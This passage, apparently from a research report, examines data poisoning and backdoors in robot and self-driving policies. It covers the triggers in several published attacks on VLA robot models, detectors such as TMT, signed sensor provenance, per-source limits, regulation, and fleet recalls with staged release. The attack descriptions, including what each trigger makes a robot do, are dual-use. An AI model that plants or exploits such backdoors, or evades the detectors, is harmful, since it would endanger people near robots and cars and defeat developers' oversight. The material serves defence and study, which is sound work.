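The objects were computer-designed models from a public collection, not lidar scans of a road, and the attack made the classifier worse overall but didn't plant a backdoor. The 40% poisoning rate is also far higher than anyone could achieve by staging scenes. The result is still a good reason to filter data before training a generator on it and to inspect the generator's output.

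### Five altered episodes on two industrial arms

If poisoned data gets past the filters, a developer can try to repair the trained policy or block the trigger while the robot works. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on two commercial robot arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. Each arm learned to sort screws by colour and to move parts from a table to a tray.

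The team altered five demonstrations, a poisoning rate of 0.1, which implies about 50 in total. They added an ordinary workshop object near the edge of the scene and changed the recorded movement so that the arm dropped what it was lifting. Because the recorded actions were wrong, this was not clean-label poisoning. The attack also requires control of the dataset. With the object in view, it worked in 9 of 10 trials on both FANUC tasks, and in 10 of 10 and 8 of 10 on the xArm tasks. Without the object, the arms completed their normal tasks in 8 to 10 of 10 trials.

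The first defence was fine-tuning on clean data. The second was a program that edits each image before it reaches the policy. It marks the objects that matter for the task, checks which other parts of the image the policy attends to, and removes the suspicious parts. The team tested both defences on the sorting task with the trigger in view.

| Defence | Attack worked | Sorting task completed |
|---|---|---|
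| Fine-tuning (2%) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning (4%) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning (8%) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Removing suspicious image regions | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With only five trials, a gap as large as the one between 4 and 1 would appear by chance about one time in five even if both defences were equally good at stopping attacks. The difference in completed tasks is much stronger evidence, since a split of 0 and 5 would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The results in the last row add up to six, so either one trial counted in both columns or the columns come from separate runs.

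The image program hardly slowed the robot. On a small on-board computer, it completed 29 task cycles in ten minutes instead of 32.

This defence doesn't depend on how the poison entered, so it could also help against a clean-label backdoor. But it assumes that the trigger lies outside the task area. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could put the trigger on the workpiece or the arm itself, although the arm's movements would often hide it there. Deciding which parts of the image don't matter is much harder on a road, where a program that removed a suspicious patch of pavement could also remove a child from the image.

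Fine-tuning also failed to remove the backdoor in *FlowHijack* (2026). The paper tested a simpler check, which rejects any movement that ends too far from the target. With a limit of 10 centimetres, the check reduced the success rate of an attack that locks the arm in one position from 100% to 17.8%. It would not stop an attack whose movements end near the target.

### TMT, an alarm for triggered robots

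*TMT* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a VLA's internal calculations while the robot works. The detector learns from runs the developer trusts to contain no trigger. One part learns what the policy's inputs normally look like after initial processing, and the other learns how the internal values normally change from one layer to the next. The detector raises an alarm if either part finds an unusually large deviation.

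The team trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on others, with three backdoors.

| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Triggered runs detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | A white patch makes the robot fail | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | A box in view redirects it to the attacker's goal | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | The word "carefully" and a red dot make it open its gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

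For GoBA and DropVLA, none of the ten other detectors compared with TMT caught half of the triggered runs. In two new tasks on a real robot arm with the GoBA backdoor, TMT detected every triggered run without a false alarm, but so did RND, an older and simpler method.

The detector may be weaker against the first attack it encounters, because its second part monitors a pair of layers that TMT selects only after the first part has flagged a triggered run. On new tasks with DropVLA, the first part alone detected only 15.2% of triggered runs. A large fleet could also produce many false alarms. If its robots carried out 100,000 tasks a day, a false alarm rate of 0.57% would mean 570 false alarms a day, and a rate of 8.57% would mean 8,570.

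The same paper reports repairing the policy by training a copy to act the same way whether or not the trigger is present. This raised success on triggered tasks from almost zero to between 92% and 96%. The training requires paired images of the same scene with and without the trigger, so the developer must already have found the trigger.

### Three tests for a cue at five junctions

Suppose attackers have put blue squares at five of a city's 1,000 junctions, all places where every driver has to turn left. Three kinds of test could show the carmaker, before release, whether its driving policy has learned the squares as a false cue for turning left. The discussion below is reasoning about this invented case, not an experimental result.

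The developer can **mask or swap objects**, editing an object out of a clip or into another one, and check whether the steering changes. Masking alone can miss the problem. In the two-input model of the billboard experiment, masking the billboard lowers the score at a green light from 10 to 1, which still means "go", while swapping the picture reverses the decision. Similarly, a car may still turn left at the five junctions when the square is masked, because the road is still visible, so pasting the square into clips of straight roads is more informative.

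However, this test can reveal the square as a trigger only if someone includes it among the objects to paste. A developer could test 1,000 kinds of object automatically, but they form almost 500,000 pairs, so the developer could easily miss a trigger made of two objects together. The policy may also react differently to a pasted square than to a real one.

Developers can **hold out whole places** by keeping all clips from some junctions out of training. If they instead divide clips at random, the same junction can appear in both training and testing, and a policy that has memorised it will pass. If the developer holds out 100 of the 1,000 junctions, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them has a blue square. But the road also goes left there, so a policy that relies on the square will still pass. The test would expose the cue only if a held-out junction had a square where the road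 goes straight.

The developer trains one policy on all the data and another without the clips from one district, then compares their steering on the same test clips. If all five junctions are in that district, only the first policy will have learned to respond to the blue square, but the two will still agree on any clip without one. To expose the difference without having to suspect the square in advance, the developer could cut objects out of the district's clips, paste them into clips from elsewhere and see which ones make the policies disagree.

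This comparison misses a cue that attackers have spread across the city. In the simple model where 51 clips were enough, an attack using 250 clips spread evenly over five districts would still work after any one district was removed, because 200 clips would remain. Two policies also differ somewhat by chance even when they train on the same data, so the developer needs several training runs of each kind. Influence estimates could help the developer choose which districts to leave out, but the developer also needs a reliable record of where each clip came from.

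## Signed sensor data and records of origin

A record of where a clip came from, known as its provenance, is useful only if nobody can change it unnoticed. Suppose a car films a blue square beside a left-hand bend, and a frame from that clip ends up in a training set. Existing designs, most of them made for other purposes, could protect the record of the frame's origin at each stage.

### From the camera to a signed clip

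The first weak point is inside the car, where camera chips commonly send images to the processor over a connection called CSI-2. With standard CSI-2, the processor can't tell whether the images come from the camera. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that somebody with access to the wiring could feed in fake video using commercially available hardware.

*MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes specifications that the MIPI Alliance, the industry body behind CSI-2, has written to close this gap. The camera chip and the processor first check each other's identity and agree on a secret number. The chip uses the secret to calculate a short tag from the image data, and the processor repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed the image on the way, the tags don't match. A frame counter reveals missing or repeated frames, according to the alliance's *MIPI CSE*.

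These checks use power and computing time. To reduce both, a carmaker can choose to detect changes without encrypting the images, and can protect only part of each frame or none of it. The checks also delay start-up. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a mode, planned for 2026, that halves the number of security exchanges needed before the video starts.

This protection ends at the processor, so the car needs to sign the frame before sending it to the manufacturer. The car first calculates the frame's hash, a short number that identifies its contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The car then uses its private key, a secret number, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key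 can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it. The manufacturer issues certificates that show which public keys belong to its cars.

Anyone who steals the private key can use it to sign any data. Jang cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras. In Jang's design, the key never leaves trusted hardware, an isolated part of the chip that the device's ordinary software cannot read or change. The same part compresses the image, adds the time and position from other trusted components, and signs the result. A trusted satellite receiver can still pick up a false signal, so the manufacturer should also compare the position with the map and the car's earlier movements.

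The signed details need a common format. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, best known from photography and journalism, is an open standard for attaching such details to a file. *Origin Lens* (2026) describes the four parts of its manifest: statements about how the file was made, a claim that collects them, a signature, and a hash of the image. Cars are often offline when they record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends version 2.3 of the standard for devices that sign offline, because their certificates can show how secure the devices are.

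### From the signed clip to the trained model

At the manufacturer, an insider could still delete the clip or replace its record. A tamper-evident log makes this visible. For four clips with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the log calculates

root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)),

where *H* is the hash function. Changing any clip's record changes the root. If an outside auditor keeps a copy of each day's root, the manufacturer cannot rewrite last month's log without the auditor noticing. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and it is cheap to check. Showing that one clip belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

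*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends this kind of record to the trained model. It hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves a stage of development, and the signed record of each stage includes the hashes of the records before it, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its data. The processing runs in trusted hardware on the server, and the records use the C2PA format. In preliminary tests with two language models, the system lengthened training by less than 8%.

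The overhead could be different for a fleet's video archive, which is much larger than the text in those tests. According to *Sentry* (2025), ordinary signing tools first load data into the main processor's memory, which considerably slows large systems. Sentry hashes data on the graphics processors that do the training, and its type of hash lets it check a dataset efficiently even after the training program has shuffled it.

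Robotics took up data provenance late. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026), published in May, reported no known earlier study that modelled provenance for robot data. A month later, *RoboLineage* (2026) presented a system that records why the developer accepted each robot episode, freezes the list of accepted episodes before training, and links each policy version to that list and to its parent version. *Traceable World State* (2026), published in October, adds a tamper-evident log of what a robot believed about its surroundings and why. It is a prototype that has passed 38 software tests.

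Data with a complete record can still be bad. RoboLineage uses AI models to decide which episodes to accept. In a test with 500 episodes, these models accepted 2.1% of the 194 that human experts had rejected, while a vision-language model that simply reviewed the videos accepted 16%. The episodes the experts rejected had ordinary faults and were not attempts to fool the reviewer.

### Which attacks signed records stop

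| Protection | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tag between camera and processor | Video fed in through the wiring | A screen held in front of the lens |
| Signature from trusted hardware | Clips edited later, invented cars | A real car that somebody drives strangely |
| Trusted time and position | A false place or date added by the car's ordinary software | False satellite signals |
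| Tamper-evident log | Deleted or backdated records | Bad clips that arrived with a valid signature |
| Dataset manifest | Files swapped before training | A wrong label that the labeller signed |
| Record of the training run | Hidden changes to a model's data or code | A harmful clip that the developer approved |

Most published attacks on driving systems edited files, and signatures would block many of them. A data vendor who added traffic cones to a signed image, or altered the pixels that remain after the image is shrunk, would invalidate the signature. False measurements from a compromised data logger would still pass verification if the logger held the signing key.

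Signatures would also make it expensive to invent cars, such as the thousand on Waze. If the keys are kept in trusted hardware, the attacker needs a real car for every identity, and the manufacturer can revoke the key of any car it catches sending false data.

However, a signature proves only that a sensor recorded the scene, and an attacker can stage the scene. Every frame in the billboard experiment could have carried a valid signature, because the blue square really was beside the bend at 8.14 and the road really did turn left.

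### Limits per car, place and period

Records of origin can still help against staged scenes, because they show how many clips came from the same source. A developer can then limit how much any one source contributes to training.

Suppose a training set contains 300 genuine clips of loose tyres. An attacker adds 100 clips of tyres with a blue square beside them, so a quarter of the clips are staged. The genuine clips come from other cities and stay within every limit the developer sets. The table shows the attacker's share as the developer adds these limits one at a time.

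| How the attacker got 100 clips | No limit | Two per car | Also two per place | Also ten per city each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove one car past one tyre 100 times | 25% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Left one tyre where 100 other cars passed | 25% | 25% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Used 20 places in one city in a month, with five different cars passing each | 25% | 25% | 12% | 3% |

Like a limit on each car's uploads, the limit per car does not stop somebody who leaves props on the street, so the developer needs a limit per place as well. If the attacker uses *m* places, the limit is *c* clips per place, and there are *G* genuine clips, the attacker's share is at most

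*mc* / (*mc* + *G*).

With 20 places, this is 40/340, or 12%. The attacker would need 50 places to get back to 25%. Because of the monthly limit, they would then have to spread the work over several cities or many months, which gives reviewers more time to notice the squares.

These limits also reduce the number of poisoned clips, in the last case from 100 to 10. This reduction matters if a fixed number is enough to plant a backdoor, as it was in the language models. A limit only on the poisoned share of the dataset would let an attacker add more clips as the dataset grew.

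The drawback is that genuine hazards also cluster. A badly designed junction might produce 200 useful clips in a month, and the developer would train on only two of them. It could keep the other 198 for testing, or instead train on all 200 but give each less weight, so that together they count as two.

*AI Data Security* (2025), written by the NSA and other US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, gives similar advice for data from the web. A developer might trust a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many of them. It also suggests combining several models, since poison may affect only some of them. A carmaker that knew where each clip was recorded could train three models on clips from different places and use the median of their steering angles. If one model had learned from the blue squares and steered 20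 degrees left on a straight road while the others went straight, the car would go straight. An attacker who put squares in all three groups of places could still succeed, and running three models in every car would be expensive.

### Tracing a fault and retraining without its source

Suppose a manufacturer releases a new driving model each month, and each model continues training from the last. Clips with blue squares enter training in June. In October, a car on a straight road turns left beside a blue square, and an engineer suspects that the square caused the turn.

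The engineer looks up which dataset each version used, searches those datasets for similar squares, and finds 40 clips, which the records trace to 20 places in one city, all in the same month. Each clip looked normal on its own, but it is suspicious that they cluster in one city and month. The engineer can then examine everything else from those places and dates, including clips in which nobody has noticed a square.

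To repair the model, the manufacturer has to go back to the May version, the last one trained without the clips, and repeat the training from June onwards, leaving them out. If it has no record of which version used which clips, it might have to retrain from scratch. This can work very well if the developer finds and removes the poisoned examples, as it did for the image classifier in the spectral signatures experiment.

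The search must also cover data derived from the poisoned clips, such as the output of a generator trained on them. The NSA guidance recommends storing each lasting change to a piece of data, even cropping or resizing, as a new entry that documents the change. A developer can use these entries to find every copy of a clip and everything made from it.

### Counting clips without identifying drivers

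A limit per car conflicts with promises like Tesla's that clips aren't linked to a vehicle, because signing every clip with the same key links them all to one car. A clip's position and time can also identify somebody, especially if the clip starts outside their home.

The NSA guidance recommends both provenance tracking and anonymisation, but does not explain how to combine them. One way would be for each car's trusted hardware to sign at most two clips for the tyre rule, using a group signature, which proves that one of the manufacturer's cars signed a clip without revealing which. The manufacturer could then enforce the limit without knowing which car sent each clip. But if one clip turned out to be staged, the manufacturer could not find the others from the same car.

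As a compromise, the manufacturer could give each car a new random-looking identity every month. It could then group a car's clips within a month but not follow the car through the year. This weakens the limit on clips per car, because a car allowed two clips per identity could supply 24 in a year. Clips could also carry a rough position, such as a square kilometre, and the week instead of the exact time. That would be enough for most limits on clips per place, although the video itself may show a recognisable street.

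People may also have a right to have their recordings deleted, but the log is supposed to keep everything. If the log stores only hashes, the manufacturer can delete the video and keep the proof that it existed.

### What the rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires carmakers in many countries to have a certified system for managing cyber security risks before they can sell a new type of vehicle. It lists threats that carmakers must consider, including falsified driving data, deleted logs, manipulated sensors, staff who abuse their access to servers, and Sybil attacks. The countermeasures include storing keys securely and comparing data from different sources.

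The regulation does not mention training data. The Sybil attack it describes involves fake vehicles deceiving a real car on the road, not adding recordings to a dataset. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include poisoning if an approval authority reads it that way. They must also be able to use vehicle data to detect attacks while respecting owners' privacy, particularly with regard to consent.

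The version of UN R155 with Supplement 3 has been in force since January 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a UN working party adopted a draft Supplement 4 in September 2026, which clarifies the regulation's scope and goes to a vote in March 2027. The regulation covers road vehicles, so it does not apply to a robot in a shop. The United States, where Tesla and Waymo are based, does not apply the regulation.

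Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning attacks, which manipulate training data. Systems that keep learning after they go on sale must also limit feedback loops, in which their own biased outputs become new inputs. These requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

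Even then, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will not apply directly to cars. Article 2 exempts a group of products with their own approval laws, including vehicles, from most of the Act. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new rules for these products.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery, including many robots, into the same group to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The regulation also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI intended solely for automation or efficiency. A robot control policy for restocking shelves might therefore fall outside the requirements unless its maker also intends it to keep people safe.

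The NSA guidance is the most specific of these texts, but it is voluntary. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" them to review it. The NSA guidance recommends hashes, an append-only signed database and signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. Such signatures are sensible for cars that may stay on the road for 15 years. If the database fails its certificate check, the developer should stop the training run and audit the data.

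The guidance treats slow changes in a model's performance as probable drift, caused by a changing world, and abrupt changes as a more likely sign of attack. This would help a patient attacker, because the effect of adding two staged clips a month would look like drift, if it showed up at all.

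## Why updates fail across a fleet and how staged release limits the damage

If poisoned data gets past the filters and the records of its origin, the maker has one more chance to catch the fault when it tests and releases the new model. No maker has publicly confirmed catching poisoned data this way. But ordinary software faults have spread through whole fleets, and filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, show how makers found and removed those faults.

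On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle along the middle turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Neither Waymo had a rider, and nobody was hurt. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions.

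All 444 cars with that software had the fault. The recall covers versions going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been in use for almost 21 months before a car encountered such a tow truck. Waymo updated the whole fleet between 20 December and 12 January, before filing the recall in February. No update could have reached the second car in the few minutes after the first collision.

In Tesla's case, an update introduced the fault. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent FSD Beta 10.3 (Claims Journal, 2021) to drivers testing FSD before its general release. By Sunday morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the problem to two chips that could stop communicating when the car woke from a low-power mode. The networks that process video then ran irregularly and calculated false speeds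 for other vehicles.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening and began sending out a correction on Monday. Tesla knew of no crashes. It had received 39 reports from a group of 11,728 cars, or about one per 300 cars. If it had started with 100 cars, the chance of receiving at least one report in those two days would have been about 28%.

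### A fault that appeared only beside school buses

A more recent Waymo fault took much longer to remove. Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature was already in use when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Afterwards, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove past while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

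Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, though nobody issued a citation. In October, engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and found the cause. Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 cars in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. It linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, while the correction was still going out.

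Waymo's software fix may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the school-bus incidents it had counted came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that Waymo reports no citations since March and that NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

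Like a backdoor, the fault appeared only in the presence of a particular cue, although nobody had planted it. The new prediction method and the older feature caused it together, so a test of either one alone could have missed it. Waymo had many chances to notice the fault because school buses are on the road every school day, whereas a backdoor cue such as a blue square may not appear beside any road until an attacker puts it there.

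### How one shared fault changes the odds

A correlated failure occurs when many machines fail in the same way because they share a cause. Suppose each of 100 cars has a 1% chance of failing. The table compares cars that fail independently with cars that all fail if one shared fault is present.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars that fail | 1 | 1 |
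| Chance that at least one fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The average is the same, but a city can cope with one stopped car far more easily than with a hundred. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026), and were still investigating its cause the next day. China then suspended new licences for highly automated cars, including those of Baidu's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

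A fault in a driving policy may affect a car only when that car meets a certain condition, so it need not stop every car at once. If the condition arises once per 1,000 vehicle-days, a single car meets it about once in three years, but a fleet of 3,000 meets it three times a day. If the maker took 56 days to remove the fault, the fleet would meet the condition 168 times.

These encounters cluster because cars in a fleet use the same roads. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into closed motorway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An attacker could produce such a cluster on purpose by putting a backdoor's trigger beside a busy road, or at many junctions on the same morning.

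### From stored scenes to the whole fleet

A careful maker starts with regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Engineers run the new version on stored scenes for which they know the right response. For example, Waymo could keep its recordings of the angled pickup and test every later version on them. These tests are quick and repeatable, but a recording doesn't change in response to what the car does. If the new version brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the next images show the view from a place that a car running the new version would not have reached.

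Simulation solves this by calculating a new view after every action and moving the other vehicles in response. Engineers can also vary a scene. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A simulator could hide the officer for one second or five, behind a van or a bus. But it tests only the variations that engineers or their programs include.

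Engineers can then run the new version in shadow mode while the old one drives, and look at the moments when the two disagree. At a school bus, the old version might wait when the new one would move. Many disagreements are harmless, so someone has to sort them. Shadow mode also doesn't test how the new version handles the results of its own decisions, and the car needs enough computing power to run both versions.

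Next, the maker lets the new version drive a small group of cars, then a larger one, and finally the whole fleet. If something goes wrong, the maker stops the release and restores the previous version (a rollback). The table covers a hypothetical release to 3,000 cars, with ten days for each stage, in which the condition arises once per 1,000 vehicle-days.

| Stage | Cars | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one | New version drives? |
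|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 3,000 | 30 | almost 100% | No |
| First group | 50 | 0.5 | 39% | Yes |
| Wider release | 500 | 5 | 99% | Yes |
| Whole fleet | 3,000 | 30 | almost 100% | Yes |

The first group of cars will probably not encounter this condition, so staged release works best against faults that appear within days in any car. Shadow mode allows many more encounters without risk to passengers, but somebody still has to recognise the error among the disagreements.

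Waymo's school-bus filing documents part of a staged release process. Waymo deployed the August release widely about four weeks after its release date. After engineers wrote the correction, a Field Safety Committee decided to send it out ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo then validated it and deployed it gradually. The filing doesn't give the size of the first group or the conditions for moving to the next stage, so an outsider cannot calculate which faults the process should catch.

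Passing these checks does not guarantee that a correction works. After the Bay Area incidents, Waymo updated its cars in June 2026 to recognise motorway construction zones better. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo knew exactly what it was trying to correct, whereas a maker looking for a backdoor may not know whether there is one.

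### What 10,000 clean encounters can rule out

Suppose a new version handles *n* stop signs without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

This chance falls to 5% when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If the error rate were higher than 3/*n*, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one error. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

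After 10,000 clean encounters, the bound is 0.03%. At that rate, 3,000 cars that each pass 100 stop signs a day would make 90 errors a day. The same formula applies to distance. Tesla's 793,000 test miles in Europe without a collision caused by FSD are still consistent with a rate of one such collision every 264,000 miles.

The formula assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble those the fleet will meet later. Ten thousand passes through one junction provide little evidence about other junctions. A release tested in July may encounter almost no school buses before September.

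For a backdoor, *n* counts only the tests that included the trigger. If none did, *n* is zero and the tests put no upper bound on the failure rate when the trigger is present. A policy triggered by a blue square can then behave perfectly at every stage and still fail every time one appears.

Suppose blue squares appear beside one in a million of the stop signs that cars pass. A test of 10,000 encounters has a 99% chance of including no squares, and the maker would need about three million for a 95% chance of seeing one. After the release, an attacker can put squares at 100 junctions in a night, and the error rate measured in the test no longer applies. Searching for dangerous situations helps only if the search tries the right ones. A standard tool mostly missed the rhythmic driving that made BADControl's poisoned controllers crash.

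### Test clips from the same uploads

A maker that sets aside some of its uploaded clips for testing may put the attacker's clips in the test too. Suppose the test contains 10,000 left-hand bends, and 100 of them have a blue square beside the road. A clean policy that steers correctly in 98% of the clips makes 200 mistakes, about two of them beside a square. A poisoned policy that is otherwise identical turns left at every square, so it gets those two right and scores 98.02%, which would give the maker a slight reason to prefer it.

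False labels do more damage. The maker might test on four takeovers from a rare situation, two honest ones that go straight and two false ones that steer left. A policy that always goes straight would then score the same as one that always steers left, because each matches two of the four.

Poisoned tests could even block a repair. Suppose the current version has learned to swerve and so passes both false clips. A corrected version would go straight and fail them. This would look like a regression, and an automatic rule against regressions would block the correction until somebody watched the clips. This scenario follows from how such tests work, but nobody appears to have tried it on a driving fleet.

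The maker can avoid the problem by collecting test scenes separately, with its own drivers and cars, and never training on them. This is slow for rare events. If a condition occurs once per 1,000 vehicle-days, twenty test cars would meet it every 50 days and need almost 14 years to record it 100 times. The maker would therefore have to stage most such scenes on a closed track or in simulation. Staging also lets engineers put unusual objects where they contradict the road, such as a blue square beside a straight lane.

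### Different models in one fleet

A maker could run two models, each in half of its cars. If each model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault, and the faults are independent, the chance that the whole fleet is faulty falls from 1% with a single model to 0.01%. The chance that at least half of the fleet is faulty rises from 1% to almost 2%. The average number of faulty cars stays the same, but if only one model is faulty, the other half of the fleet can keep working.

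The two chances are independent only if the models' faults come from different sources. Two networks with different designs may both learn the blue square if they train on the same uploads. To avoid this, the maker would need to train them on clips from different places and owners, which leaves each network with less data about rare events.

Two models also require more testing. If the maker divides 10,000 clean encounters equally between them, the upper bound for each rises from 0.03% to 0.06%. Returning both to 0.03% takes twice as many encounters. Engineers also have to correct every ordinary fault in both models, which leaves less time for other repairs.

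A cheaper version of the idea is to leave some cars on the previous release for a few weeks so they can take over if the new one fails. During those weeks, they lack the new release's safety corrections. This approach also doesn't protect against a backdoor introduced several releases ago, because both releases would contain it.

### Brakes that do not depend on the policy

A separate safety layer can override the policy. It might use radar or lidar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and brake if a collision is close, regardless of the policy's steering and speed commands. This could limit the harm from many backdoors because the layer does not need to recognise the trigger.

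In Tesla's 2021 fault, the safety layer, automatic emergency braking, relied on speeds from the car's video networks. When those speeds were false, it braked for no reason. Tesla then had to switch it off on some cars, which left them without that protection. A safety layer with its own sensors and processor would be less likely to fail for the same reason as the policy.

Even a reliable collision-avoidance layer allows some dangerous behaviour. The Waymos that passed stopped school buses hit nobody, and their collision avoidance was working normally. A separate rule could keep the car stopped while a bus has its stop arm out, but the car would still have to recognise the arm. Engineers would also need to write such a rule for every danger they could think of.

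False stops are the main drawback of running the layer. If it brakes unnecessarily once in 10,000 hours of driving, and 3,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, the fleet makes three unnecessary stops a day, each of which risks a rear-end collision. Detectors that look for triggers in the policy's internal values add more false alarms.

### Going back to an older version

A maker can roll back an update quickly when it knows which release introduced the fault. Tesla acted within a day because the reports began the morning after the update. Waymo wrote a correction to its new release for the school-bus fault, although the problem had not appeared in earlier releases. Restoring an old release would also have removed every other improvement made since August.

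That loss grows the further back the maker has to go. Going back five months to remove a backdoor also brings back every fault the maker corrected in that time. A Waymo with software from before 20 December 2023 would again misjudge the angled pickup. The maker therefore needs to keep old versions ready to run and know which hazards each one has.

An operator can also change where its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed for floodwater on a 40 mph road but drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict its whole fleet of 3,791 cars, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still working on the final software in May. These restrictions work for hazards that the operator can predict from a map or a weather forecast. If the trigger is a movable object, the operator does not know which streets to avoid until its cars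 start reporting the object.

### The cost of holding back a safety fix

Each stage of a release also delays the corrections in it. Suppose a known fault causes three incidents a day in a fleet of 3,000 cars, and the correction has a 1% chance of introducing a worse fault. If every car had the new fault, it would cause 300 incidents a day, and the maker would take a day to withdraw it. Sending the correction to every car at once therefore causes 0.01 × 300 = 3 incidents on average from the new fault.

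If the maker instead tries the correction on 30 cars for a day, the trial would have about a 95% chance of revealing the worse fault if the fault is present. But the known fault would cause about three incidents among the other 2,970 cars while they wait. The two plans would do roughly the same harm. If the maker spread the correction evenly over 12 days, the known fault would cause about 18 incidents in the meantime. The slower release would be worthwhile only if the chance of the worse fault were above about 6%.

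Delaying a routine update does much less harm than delaying an urgent fix, so a slow release makes sense. Slow releases are harder to use with systems that learn continuously. AgiBot's 16 robots receive new policies within minutes, and a ten-day trial of each version would nearly stop their learning. The team could try each version on two robots first, or send out only one version a day.

An operator can make waiting safer by first keeping its cars away from the danger. Waymo did this after the Bay Area incidents, which limited service for five weeks. It restricted motorway driving on 19 May, began updating the cars on 16 June and started using motorways again on 25 June. In November 2026, after the later incidents, it stopped motorway driving again, this time without a finished correction.

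For the school-bus fault, the equivalent would have been to stop driving while children travelled to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, describes how the Austin school district asked Waymo to do this after documenting 19 violations. Waymo would have given up some of its busiest hours, but it would have protected the children before engineers found the cause.
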